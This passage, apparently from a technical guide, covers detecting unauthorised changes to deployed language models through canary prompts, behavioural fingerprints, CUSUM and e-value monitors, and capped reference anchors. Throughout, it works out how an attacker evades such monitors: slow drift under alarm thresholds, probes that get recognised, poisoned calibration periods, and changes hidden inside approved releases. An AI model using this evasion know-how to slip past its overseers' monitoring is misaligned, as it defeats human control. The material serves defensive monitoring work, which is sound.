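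Using a prompt also reveals it to whoever runs the server. If the host is the suspect, it is safest to use each prompt only once, but a pool of 500 prompts, used five at a time, allows only 100 checks, enough for about three months of daily checks or four days of hourly ones. Reusing prompts is safer if the suspect is an employee who can edit the system prompt but can't read the traffic.

A server might also recognise probes and answer them differently from ordinary traffic, and a clean result would then show little about what customers receive. Optimised prompts are easy to recognise because they look like gibberish. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Ordinary 20-token passages had an average perplexity of about 20, while ESF's prompts averaged 5.6 million. When Bai and colleagues constrained the search to prompts close to natural text, perplexity fell to 66, but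 the detection rate also fell, to 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five.

Hiding the odd tokens inside a longer natural passage seems to weaken detection less. With 20 optimised tokens spread through a 100-token passage, ESF's perplexity was 43 and detection remained about as good. When Hu and colleagues did something similar, the perplexity of RESF's prompts fell from 5,729 to 32. Some trade-off between sensitivity and concealment is probably unavoidable. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that probes more sensitive than ordinary inputs must be at least partly distinguishable from them. When they made probes for image classifiers harder to recognise, the probes also became less sensitive.

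### Replacing prompts without losing the anchor

If an operator replaces all the prompts at once and records the new answers from the live system, nothing connects the new reference answers to the approved model. An overlap period, in which the operator runs both the old and new prompts, prevents this.

Suppose an operator wants to retire a set of prompts at the end of June. At the start of the month, they record a trusted copy's answers to a new set, then send both sets to the live system until the month ends. The old set still tests the system against the anchor, and the operator learns whether the new prompts cause false alarms on the live hardware. If the answers to both sets match their references throughout, the operator can drop the old set. If the answers to the old set change, the operator has to delay the replacement until someone has explained the change.

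Without a trusted copy, the new reference answers have to come from the live system. The overlap then gives weaker protection, because the old set can show only that the live system is within tolerance. With the 3-point tolerance for refusals, an attacker could keep the model just under 3 points below the current reference at each replacement. After ten replacements, the refusal rate could be almost 30 points lower without any set of prompts raising an alarm.

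A better option is for the operator to record answers to many more prompts than they need on the day of approval, and to keep the spare prompts unused and out of the attacker's reach. The operator can later use each spare set to compare the live system directly with the approved model, however many other sets they have already replaced. In the B3IT field test, finding up to five border inputs and recording 50 answers to each cost an average of $0.0045 per endpoint, so 100 sets would cost about 45 cents.

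An authorised update makes a reserve of border inputs useless because it breaks the old ties. The operator then has to build a new reserve from the approved version, preferably before that version goes live. The operator can keep using prompts that measure ordinary behaviour, such as the refusal set, to compare each new version with the first.

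## Setting the comparison and the alarm rule

After choosing canary prompts, an operator has to decide what to compare each new set of answers with and how large a difference should raise an alarm. Against slow drift, the reference matters more than the alarm rule, because no rule can detect a change that the reference already includes.

### Three references under the same drift

A monitor can compare new readings with a fixed anchor or with a sliding window of recent readings. It can also use an anchor that it replaces with the latest reading after every alarm.

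When Chauvin and colleagues ran logprob tracking on commercial APIs, they used a sliding window, comparing the latest 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them. They counted a change only when S, the average shift in the tokens' logprobs, was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 samples. An S of 1.0 is a big change, because it means a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely.

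Suppose an attacker shifts the logprobs by an average of 0.01 an hour, always in the same direction for each token, and ignore noise. The two windows are 24 hours apart, so S is only 24 × 0.01 = 0.24, however long the drift continues. The shift from a fixed reference passes 1.0 after about 100 hours and reaches 7.2 after 30 days. The attacker could shift them four times as fast and still keep S below 1.0. The 12-standard-deviation condition doesn't help, because the running mean soon rises to 0.24 too.

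Chauvin and colleagues designed this rule for abrupt changes, not for an adversary. Lacking ground truth, they set the minimum of 1.0 to filter out small shifts and the 12 standard deviations to avoid false alarms on endpoints that fluctuate a lot. An operator who copies the rule should calculate the running mean and standard deviation from values that predate both windows. Otherwise a sudden change, which takes 24 hours to affect S fully, inflates the standard deviation and raises the alarm threshold.

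The table compares the three references, using only the threshold of 1.0 and still ignoring noise.

| Change | Fixed anchor | Sliding window | Anchor reset after each alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 0.01 an hour for 30 days | Alarm from about hour 100 onwards | No alarm | Seven separate alarms |
| Sudden change of 2.0 | Alarm until someone replaces the anchor | Alarm for about a day | One alarm |
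| Step of 0.8 every month for six months | Alarm from the second month onwards | No alarm | Alarms in months 2, 4 and 6 |

These results are the same whether or not the owner authorised the change. The fixed anchor therefore produces the most false alarms, because it keeps raising alarms if staff forget to account for one update. The resetting anchor raises one alarm per update and still reacts to slow drift. But each of its seven alarms shows a change of only about 1.0, and staff would see the total of 7.2 only if they had kept the original reference.

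### What fixed and sliding references miss

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared fixed and sliding references on a group of five AI agents that question one another and remember the answers. The correct answers to some of the 50 questions changed over time, so healthy agents changed too. The monitor reduced the whole group's answers to one number and raised an alarm when that number was more than k standard deviations from the reference mean. With a fixed reference, it raised repeated false alarms. A sliding window of 200 steps mostly avoided them.

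The researchers then had one agent replace real answers with a planted phrase increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. When the agent took 100 steps to reach that rate, alarms rose sharply at every setting of k. When it took 800 steps, the alarm rate at k = 5 was almost the same as with no attack. These results come from 100 simulated runs of each case, which used a simpler program in place of the language model. In a run with real models, the slow attack also left the other agents less accurate, whereas their accuracy partly recovered after a sudden attack.

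This experiment is closer than the water-plant studies to a test of slow drift against a language-model fingerprint, though it altered the memories of a group of agents rather than a deployed model. Helm and colleagues also prove that, for independent readings, the alarm rate returns to normal once a lasting change fills the window. They conjecture that no monitor can detect every adversary without also raising alarms on legitimate learning.

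Their alarm rule has a further weakness. Suppose each reading is higher than the last by d. The newest reading is then d(w + 1)/2 above the mean of a window of the previous w readings. But the drift also spreads out the readings in the window, giving them a standard deviation of about dw/√12. The newest reading is therefore about √3, or 1.7, standard deviations above the mean, whatever the value of d. Noise aside, a rule that requires 2 or more standard deviations will never respond to a perfectly steady drift, however fast, once the drift fills the window. The attacker only has to drift slowly at the start, while the window still holds undisturbed readings.

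Fixed references miss some changes too. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer worked out which changes each kind of window misses even with unlimited data. A fixed reference misses those that cancel out within the live window. For example, if the reference refusal rate is 90%, a 24-hour window misses a model that refuses 80% of requests for half of each day and 100% for the other half. Comparing two adjacent 24-hour windows misses any daily pattern that has already started, such as an altered model that runs every night. Comparing each hour with the same hour in the reference would reveal both.

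A detector that combines several references misses only the changes that all of them miss. In tests on artificial data, Hinder and colleagues placed a change inside the period used to record the fixed reference. The fixed comparison missed it, but two sliding windows caught it. A sliding window is therefore worth running alongside a fixed reference, even though the window is weak against slow drift.

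### Stability Monitor, an anchor that resets

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes Stability Monitor, which resets its reference after each alarm. To take a fingerprint, it sends 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts, asking each prompt several times and collecting a few tokens per answer. It turns each answer into a vector, then compares two fingerprints prompt by prompt using the energy distance:

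E = 2 × average distance between an old answer and a new one − average distance between two old answers − average distance between two new answers

Like the MMD, E is close to zero if the model hasn't changed. For example, E is 0.6 if two old answers are 1.0 apart on average, two new answers are also 1.0 apart, and an old answer and a new one are 1.3 apart. Stability Monitor adds up E over all the prompts and uses a permutation test to turn the total into a p-value.

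Stability Monitor uses the first fingerprint, F₀, as the reference. It compares each later fingerprint with F₀ to get a p-value, and combines these p-values through e-values, a way of accumulating evidence explained below. When the evidence passes a threshold, Stability Monitor records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new reference.

The developers tested Stability Monitor on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. They swapped a Qwen model for a Llama, moved to a newer version of Qwen, changed the serving software, and quantised a model from 16 to 8 bits. Stability Monitor detected each of these changes at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change caused a single alarm, after which the endpoint looked stable again.

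The temperature test shows the value of keeping the reference fixed between alarms. All 18 fingerprints provided evidence about the same difference. If the monitor had compared each fingerprint with the previous one, only one comparison would have spanned the change, and the monitor would probably have missed it. In normal use, Stability Monitor takes a fingerprint every few hours, so collecting 18 could take about three days.

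The reset is risky if nobody investigates the alarm. The altered model becomes the reference and a later repair raises an alarm, as happens when B3IT searches for new border inputs on a tampered system. Until the repair, every fingerprint matches, and the only record of the change is one log entry. On an endpoint that changes often, an attacker could make a series of large changes and count on staff to dismiss each alarm as routine. An operator can reduce this risk by treating the new reference as provisional until somebody explains the alarm, and by continuing to compare the system with F₀.

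### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

A test with a 5% threshold gives a false alarm in 5% of checks on an unchanged model. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after n checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 71% after a day of hourly checks and 79% after a month of daily ones. Even with a 0.1% threshold, a month of hourly checks has about an even chance of raising at least one false alarm.

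An operator who knows the number of tests in advance can divide the threshold by that number, as the RESF test does with its 71 looks at the data. But a monitor that runs indefinitely has no fixed number of tests to divide by. Very low thresholds also require more computation. A permutation test with 1,000 random splits can't properly give a p-value below 1 in 1,001, because the real split counts as one of the possibilities. Software that leaves out the real split can report a p-value of zero, which would count as infinite evidence in some of the methods below.

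Setting a stricter threshold for each check also discards the weak evidence that slow drift produces. A run of twenty slightly low readings may be far stronger evidence than one very low reading, and CUSUM and e-values both use such runs.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up deviations in one direction. To watch for a fall in the refusal rate, the monitor updates a score C at every check:

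new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + reference − reading − k)

The allowance k is a small deviation the operator is willing to ignore. An alarm goes off when C passes a threshold h. Suppose the approved refusal rate is 90%, k is 0.5 points, h is 5, and an attacker lowers the rate by 0.4 points a day.

| Day | Share refused | Gap from the anchor | Score with the anchor | Gap from the previous day | Score with the previous day |
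|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 89.2% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 88.8% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 88.4% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 88.0% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 87.6% | 2.4 | 5.5: alarm | 0.4 | 0 |

With the anchor as the reference, CUSUM raises an alarm on day 6, two days before any single gap exceeds 3 points. With the previous day as the reference, the gap never exceeds the allowance, so the score stays at zero.

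A slower adaptive reference gives a less extreme result. A running average with a weight of 1/n lags g × n points behind a drift of g points a day, so the score stays at zero as long as g × n is no more than k. With CUSUM, the fastest drift an attacker can hide falls to k/n from r/n, which for n = 30 is a fall to 0.017 points a day from 0.1. The attack takes six times as long, but the total drift is still unlimited, and honest drift faster than 0.017 points a day now sets off the alarm too. With an anchor, any lasting fall of more than k eventually raises an alarm, so the most an attacker can hide permanently is about 0.5 points instead of 3. Helm and colleagues similarly conclude that, with a windowed reference, CUSUM keeps only the evidence it gathers while a change is entering the window.

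The noisier the readings, the higher h has to be. Suppose the readings of an unchanged model vary independently around 90% with a standard deviation of 1 point. By a standard approximation, this CUSUM then raises a false alarm about once in 930 checks and detects a lasting fall of 1 point after about 10 checks. A rule based on single readings, set to the same false alarm rate, would take about 52. For a fall of 3 points, both rules take two or three checks.

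Stopping the score at zero matters for security. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013), a set of course notes, gives an example using an older version of CUSUM, which lets the sum go negative and raises the alarm limit over time. The target is 12, and the chart should detect a rise to 13. Most of the first 30 hourly readings are low, so the sum falls to −8.1. The last five readings are all between 13.5 and 15.5, but they raise the sum only to 3.9, well below the limit of 25.6, so no alarm goes off. With a floor at zero, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 8.1, the same five readings give scores of 2.5, 4.1, 5.5, 6.5 and 9.5, so the alarm goes off at the last one. Without the floor, an attacker could make a model refuse slightly more for a month, then make it refuse less for a long period without setting off the alarm.

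### E-values

Setting a CUSUM threshold usually requires knowing how the readings vary. E-values need fewer assumptions. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) defines an e-value as a nonnegative score whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. Large values are evidence of a change.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) explains the idea as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at every check that the model has changed, and each e-value multiplies the money. If the model hasn't changed, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. If the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches $100, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however many checks it makes.

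A monitor can convert a p-value p to an e-value with Vovk and Wang's formula, e = κp^(κ−1), where the operator fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = ½, the formula becomes e = 1/(2√p).

| Check | p-value | E-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 26 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 130: alarm |

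No single check here is strong evidence, but together they pass the threshold. As with CUSUM, this works only if the reference stays fixed. If the reference is updated to include the change, the p-values return to normal and the product starts to shrink.

The plain product is slow to react after a long quiet period. With this conversion, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per check on an unchanged model, so after 100 checks it is around 4 billionths. If an attack then produces an e-value of 5 at every check, the product takes about 15 checks to reach 100, compared with 3 if the attack had begun at the start.

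Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by never letting the gambler start a bet with less than $1:

new M = e × the larger of (old M and 1)

This is CUSUM with multiplication in place of addition. The guarantee is weaker, because a threshold of c ensures only that false alarms are at least c checks apart on average. With hourly checks, a threshold of 100 allows a false alarm about every four days, and an operator who wants no more than about one a year needs a threshold of 8,760. Shin and colleagues also give a variant, e × (old M + 1), which has the same guarantee and never raises an alarm later at the same threshold.

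The other mistake is using too small a reference sample. Multiplying e-values is valid only if each one still averages at most 1 given all the earlier results. Vovk and Wang recommend averaging e-values when this condition may not hold. Stability Monitor compares every fingerprint with the same F₀ until an alarm. If F₀ is unusual, every later comparison is off in the same direction, and multiplying the e-values counts the same sampling error repeatedly.

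This effect can be large. Suppose the readings are normally distributed, the reference sample is the same size as each later sample, and the monitor bets on a shift of one standard error in one direction. For about one reference sample in four, the product will grow without limit even if the model never changes. With a reference sample 100 times larger, this would almost never happen. Averaging is safe but weak. The six e-values in the table average 2.8, which is worth no more than a bare mention on a scale quoted by Vovk and Wang. The description of Stability Monitor does not specify whether it multiplies or averages e-values.

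A trusted copy avoids the problem because it can supply new reference answers for every check. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send each new prompt to both the approved model and the live one. They score both answers for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network trained only on earlier batches sets the bets. The operator can also set a tolerance for acceptable change. Because the approved model stays fixed, an attacker can use up this tolerance only once.

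Richter and colleagues tested the method with no tolerance on three open models. They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. For the Llama model, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers. False alarms stayed below the 5% limit.

A monitor that learns from customers' traffic instead of canary prompts can also adapt to changes in what people ask without adapting to changes in how the model responds. Prinster and colleagues built WATCH on this distinction. In their example, a model predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis. If the patients become somewhat younger, WATCH adjusts its comparison and raises no alarm. It does raise one if a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, because the same inputs then lead to different outcomes. This approach needs the true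 outcomes, which a chatbot operator often doesn't have.

### Setting thresholds from a clean period

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes a general procedure of choosing a score, estimating how it normally behaves, and applying a rule for detecting lasting departures from that behaviour. To estimate normal behaviour, an operator needs a period when they know the model was unaltered, for example because the hashes of every component matched throughout. A period without complaints isn't enough. As Helm and colleagues point out, an attacker who is active during this period shapes the record the monitor will use later.

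Two weeks of readings is a reasonable minimum, since it covers busy and quiet hours and two weekends. The operator can build the reference from the first week and run the monitor on the second as if it were live. Using the same readings for both would make the model look more stable than it is.

The next step is to decide how many false alarms a year the team can investigate. With hourly checks, four a year means one in 2,190 checks, and two clean weeks contain only 336. If none of these raises an alarm, the team can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/336, or 0.9%, which could still mean 78 false alarms a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 2,190 takes about 6,600 clean checks with no alarms. That is nine months of hourly checks on one system, but a trusted copy on the same hardware and software can run them much sooner.

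For CUSUM, a good allowance is half the smallest lasting shift worth investigating. Maghsoodloo's derivation gives the same value. The operator then replays the clean readings many times and raises h until false alarms are rare enough. The replays should shuffle whole days instead of single readings. Neighbouring readings tend to resemble each other, so shuffling them one by one would break up the natural runs of low readings and make h too small. If several scores or references can each raise an alarm, the operator has to count all their false alarms together.

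### Testing with planted changes

An operator can use clean data to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, but must plant changes to find out what it misses. The operator should plant them on a test copy and let the reference keep updating as usual.

The operator can simulate a gradual change to the weights by fine-tuning the copy, saving it every few steps and serving the saved versions in order. They can simulate a gradual change to the system prompt by sending a growing share of the canary prompts to a version with the edited prompt. The second method tests how the monitor handles a slow shift in the average, though a real attacker might reword the prompt little by little instead.

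The test by Helm and colleagues is a good guide for choosing attack speeds. Their attacks reached the same end point in either half the length of the reference window or four times its length, and they also ran the system without an attack. An operator should add a completely sudden change and a much slower one, and start each at a different time of day. The operator should also repeat the tests, because a monitor that catches a change in all of 30 runs could still be missing about 10% of such changes.

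Some planted changes should target particular rules. To test a CUSUM, the operator can first move the behaviour in the harmless direction. To test a monitor that pools a whole day's readings, they can alter the model only at night. To test an anchor that resets, they can make a second change straight after the first alarm.

For each run, the operator should compare how much the model's behaviour had changed by the first alarm with the largest change they could accept. If the monitor detects the sudden version of a change but misses the slow one, the reference is probably shifting along with the slow change, and lowering the threshold will mostly add false alarms. If it misses both, the canary prompts or the threshold are not sensitive enough.

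## Updating the reference without accepting unauthorised changes

A reference that adapts can still reveal an unauthorised change if a fixed anchor limits how far the reference can move and whoever replaces the anchor uses evidence that doesn't come from the live system. Meeting both conditions takes effort. Some operators would rather let the reference adapt freely or never let it adapt, and there is a good case for each choice.

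### The case for adapting

Legitimate change is constant, so a fixed reference goes out of date. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on five attack detectors for industrial plants, using data from SWaT, the water treatment plant in the autoencoder studies. They kept each detector's threshold from training, which should have flagged 1% of normal readings. Four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of them. No team can investigate alarms at that rate, so people would ignore them.

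Other tests found milder versions of the same problem. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied how to detect groups of accounts that jointly copy a provider's model. Thresholds set once on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later attack-free weeks, against an intended 1%. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs. With a threshold set on training data, they flagged 19.4% of ordinary inputs instead of the intended 10%. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports that malware classifiers retrained after each detected drift were far more accurate than those never retrained, and only slightly less accurate than those retrained on a schedule.

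### The case against automatic updates

If a reference updates itself, anyone who can change the system can get the change accepted by making it slowly. In Khilar's study, attackers gradually increased their activity over the eight weeks that the monitor used for calibration, which cut detection from 95% of weeks to 12%. In a final test on later data, the most robust detector's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the rates of two others fell to 2% or below.

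The alarm threshold was the weak point because it was set at the 99th percentile of past scores. Once the attack made up more than 1% of the history, its own scores determined the threshold. Contamination doesn't always do so much damage. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that finds backdoored inputs by comparing them with a trusted set of examples. When 5% of the trusted set carried the same backdoor, one version's AUC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931. A threshold based on rare extreme values therefore needs at least as much protection as the reference itself.

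Adaptation can also degrade a detector even without an attacker. One type of detector that Balachandran tested collects examples of unfamiliar inputs from live traffic. When few inputs were actually unfamiliar, it collected ordinary ones by mistake. It then misclassified similar ordinary inputs as unfamiliar and collected those too, until they made up more than 90% of the collection. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and came in bursts, the AUC fell by an average of 0.163.

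Shi and colleagues compared never updating the reference, always updating it and updating it selectively on 15 combinations of detector and plant. The mean AUC was 0.751 without updates, 0.759 with constant updates and 0.809 when they updated only the seven references that had clearly gone stale. In each of the other eight cases, the old reference was still good and updating it made detection worse.

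Their test for a stale reference checks whether typical readings stay far from it. Shi and colleagues point out that a long attack has the same effect, so the test can indicate that an update is needed in the middle of an attack. The test also used the whole recording, which an operator wouldn't have at the time.

### Why outputs alone cannot settle it

Suppose an owner approves an edit to the system prompt that lowers a model's refusal rate from 90% to 84%. Now suppose an employee makes exactly the same edit without approval. The model's answers have the same distribution in both cases, so for any rule that sees only the answers,

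Pr(alarm | unauthorised edit) = Pr(alarm | authorised edit)

If the operator tunes the rule to raise no alarm for 95% of authorised edits like this one, it will also miss 95% of unauthorised edits of the same kind. Better statistics and more prompts can't separate the two, because the model's answers don't depend on whether the edit was approved.

Khilar proves a version of this that accounts for how often the innocent event happens. To apply it to model updates, suppose a legitimate change that looks exactly like the attack occurs in a share π of weeks, and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. The monitor can then detect the attack with probability at most α/π. If α is 1% and π is 20%, this limit is 5%. If such changes are rarer than the permitted false alarms, the formula sets no limit, since the operator can investigate every one without exceeding the permitted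 rate. This is why a plain anchor works well for a system that rarely changes.

Balachandran proves a similar limit for a stream of inputs in which only some are hostile. Suppose a detector may flag at most 10% of ordinary inputs, even after those inputs drift. Suppose also that 5% of the stream is hostile and looks just like the most unusual tenth of the ordinary inputs. Together, the hostile inputs and the ordinary ones they resemble make up 14.5% of the stream (5% plus a tenth of the other 95%). Drift alone could have produced the same stream, so the detector can flag only 10% of it without risking a breach of its limit. At best it catches 10/14.5 of the hostile inputs, or 69%.

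Telling authorised changes from unauthorised ones takes outside information. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change in a model hosted by Parasail. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* reports that Parasail's team confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had switched to another hardware provider, which the fingerprints alone could not have shown.

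The most useful outside information for an operator is a signed release record, which shows what the owner approved, and a trusted copy, which shows how the approved version behaves. The record isn't enough by itself, because an attacker can make a change on the same day as an approved one so that the operator attributes the effects of both to the approved change.

### A capped adaptive reference

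An operator can use an anchor to limit an adaptive reference. The bound below is newly derived from the triangle inequality and has not been published or tested.

The monitor keeps an anchor a and an adaptive reference c, which starts at a. It raises an alarm if a new reading x is more than h away from c. Otherwise, it moves c towards x in the usual way, but never further than C from a.

Suppose a reading raises no alarm. It is then within h of the adaptive reference, which is itself within C of the anchor. Writing d for distance,

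d(x, a) ≤ d(x, c) + d(c, a) ≤ h + C

Undetected displacement therefore never exceeds C + h. The proof doesn't depend on the length of the attack, the update formula or what the attacker knows.

If h = 3 and the memory is 20 checks, then by Kloft and Laskov's formula an attacker can move an uncapped reference by 3/20 = 0.15 units per check, or 15 units in 100 checks. The live system can be another 3 units ahead of the reference. With a cap of C = 2, the reference reaches the cap after 14 checks, and the live system can be at most 5 units from the anchor without an alarm, however long the attack lasts.

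A fixed anchor with a tolerance of 5 would have the same worst case, but it would miss more sudden changes. Suppose legitimate drift has slowly raised the readings by 2 units, and an attacker then lowers them by 4 overnight. The new reading is 4 units from the adaptive reference, which sets off the alarm, but only 2 units from the anchor, well within the tolerance of 5.

The bound holds only if the distance measure obeys the triangle inequality. Differences in refusal rates obey it, as does the average logprob difference if the list of tokens stays the same. The energy distance and the MMD are usually calculated in squared form, which doesn't obey it, so the operator should take their square roots. P-values can't be used because they aren't distances. The bound also assumes that the tolerance h is fixed. If the monitor adjusts h to recent noise, the limit becomes C plus the largest h it allows,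 so h needs a cap too.

A CUSUM of the displacement from the anchor can lower the limit for lasting changes. With an allowance of 2.5 units, honest drift of up to 2 units does not raise an alarm, but any lasting displacement above 2.5 eventually does. With a threshold of 5, the CUSUM detects a steady displacement of 3 units in about ten checks. The attacker can then move as far as 5 units from the anchor only briefly.

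None of this limits the harm that a small measured change can do. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and compared their prediction errors with a fixed baseline. At one drift rate, a one-legged robot fell over after an average of 25 steps, and no detector went off because the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The robot was already unstable and fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift. The operator has to work out how much damage a change of C + h could do before deciding that it is acceptable.

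### What the cap costs

Unrecorded legitimate drift must also stay within C. Once it exceeds C, the adaptive reference can no longer follow it, and the excess uses up the tolerance meant for noise. Suppose the readings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, with h = 3 and C = 2 as before.

| Honest drift from the anchor | Share of readings that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
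| Up to 2 units, once the reference has caught up | 0.3% |
| 3 units | 2.3% |
| 4 units | 16% |
| 5 units | 50% |

An operator can choose C by starting from the largest change they can accept, setting h according to the noise, and setting C to what is left. If that is too little for normal drift, they need better measurements. Averaging four independent readings per check halves the noise, so the operator could lower h to 1.5 and raise C to 3.5, keeping the total at 5.

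The monitor should also notify someone when the reference reaches its cap, because by then the system has changed by C without a recorded reason. In the example, an attacker moving at full speed would trigger this notice after 14 checks, even though no reading had set off the alarm.

### Replacing the anchor at each release

The cap only helps if the anchor is trustworthy, and a new release usually needs a new anchor. Measuring the live system just after the release is the easiest way to get one, but as with canary answers recorded on the live system, the new anchor then includes any undetected change, here up to 5 units. If the operator does this at each of 12 releases, the total undetected change can reach 60 units.

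If each new anchor comes from a trusted copy of the approved release, the limit stays at 5, because nothing the attacker did to the live system affects the copy. If the copy's hardware shifts its readings by up to b, the limit becomes 5 + b and stays there even after 12 releases, because the error doesn't build up.

Comparing outputs with those of a trusted copy assumes that the approved files are clean. If an attacker alters a release before its owner approves it, the trusted copy will contain the same alteration, and the comparison won't reveal it. Detecting it requires checks on the files and on how they were produced, such as hashes and proofs about updates.

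### The update procedure

The owner and the operator should do the following in this order:

1. Record the approved change before it goes live. The record should list the new weights, prompts and settings with their hashes, and state who approved them and when each group of servers will get them. The approver should sign it with a key that the people who deploy the release don't have.
2. Install the approved version on the trusted copy and send it the canary prompts. Its answers are the prediction for the live system.
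3. After the release, send the same prompts to the live system and compare its answers with the prediction, using the normal tolerance.
4. If they match, make the trusted copy's answers the new anchor and restart the adaptive reference from there. Keep the old anchor together with its release record.

Suppose the trusted copy predicts that an update will lower refusals from 90% to 84%. With a tolerance of 3 points, a live rate of 83% passes and 79% raises an alarm. Staff who knew only that the update would reduce refusals might have accepted 79%, which includes a 5-point cut that nobody approved.

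Large providers often release an update to some servers first. If a share f of requests goes to the new version, the expected result is

(1 − f) × old rate + f × new rate

With 30% of requests on the new version, the expected refusal rate is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 84 = 88.2%. The operator should take the new version's share of requests, f, from the release record, because estimating it from the live answers would let an attacker's change pass as a faster rollout.

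The people who build an update shouldn't know all the prompts used to test it, since they could train the system to give the expected answers. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend a public set of prompts, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If the answers to the public prompts stay the same while the answers to the private ones change, someone has probably tuned the system to pass the public check.

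Old anchors are useful when an owner reverses an update. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then rolled it back within four days. The public name stayed the same, as Ristea and Mavroudis note, so users couldn't tell which version they had. Someone with an anchor from before the update could have checked whether the rollback restored the old behaviour. The incident also shows that an approved change can be bad. If the canary prompts measure flattery, the second step can reveal a problem like this before release.

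Customers of a closed model can't follow this procedure because they have no trusted copy. They can ask the provider to notify them of changes, but the largest total change they could miss still grows with each release.

### What a human approver needs to see

A person should approve any change to the anchor. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a practical guide without test results, recommends this for all significant changes to a baseline. It also recommends that different people hold the rights to monitor, configure and retrain a detector. Separating these rights matters most when the suspect is an insider, who could otherwise change the model and then approve the new reference.

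Approvers can still let slow drift through if they see only the latest step. Twelve requests to move the anchor by 5 units may each look reasonable, so each request should also show the total distance from the oldest anchor and how much of it the approved changes explain. Suppose the refusal rate was 90% at first approval, and the trusted copy predicted a fall of 6 points for one later update and a rise of 2 for another. The expected rate is now 86%. If the live rate is 83%, the approved updates don't explain the 3-point difference, even if no single comparison exceeded its tolerance.

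Checking each new item separately isn't enough either. In the malware tests by Yang and colleagues, the simulated analyst labelled every added program correctly. The poisoned programs still got into the training data, because each one was harmless and they did damage only as a group.

### Delaying and freezing updates

Some monitors wait before learning from new data so that people have time to discover a problem and discard the affected readings. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that when true outcomes arrive late, poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone detects it. The delay should therefore be longer than it normally takes to detect a problem.

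Delaying updates to the reference helps little if nobody looks at the data in the meantime. Extending the moving-average formula shows that if an uncapped reference learns from each reading d checks late, an attacker can move the reference by h/(n + d) per check in the long run, instead of h/n. With h = 3, n = 20 and d = 20, the speed falls from 0.15 to 0.075 units per check. A memory of 40 checks with no delay would slow the attacker equally, and either change makes the reference lag equally far behind honest drift.

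A monitor can also stop updating its reference after unusual movement. Abstractions Lab suggests alerts when a key feature of the reference shifts by more than 20%, when the reference moves faster than it has before, or when several related features move together. These signs are less useful against an attacker who deliberately moves slowly, and legitimate changes can cause them too. *Online AutoML* (2026) describes a test of poisoning attacks on detectors for networks of connected devices, where very few drift alarms coincided with poisoning. An operator who froze the reference at every drift alarm would mostly be reacting to something other than poisoning.

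Shi and colleagues measured the effect of freezing the reference. They updated their references every hour using the previous 12 hours of data, with a delay of one hour. In the version with a freeze, they skipped an update if more than 20% of the last hour's readings were above an alarm level. The SWaT data include an attack that lasts ten hours. The table gives the AUC for each detector.

| Detector | Fixed reference | Hourly updates | Hourly updates with freeze |
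|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.709 | 0.920 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

Freezing helped FuSAGNet a lot and GDN a little, but it did not help TranAD or GeCo. One likely reason is that the alarm level for the freeze was based on recent readings, so a long attack could raise it. The freeze also ended after at most 24 skipped updates, so a patient attacker could have waited for it to end.

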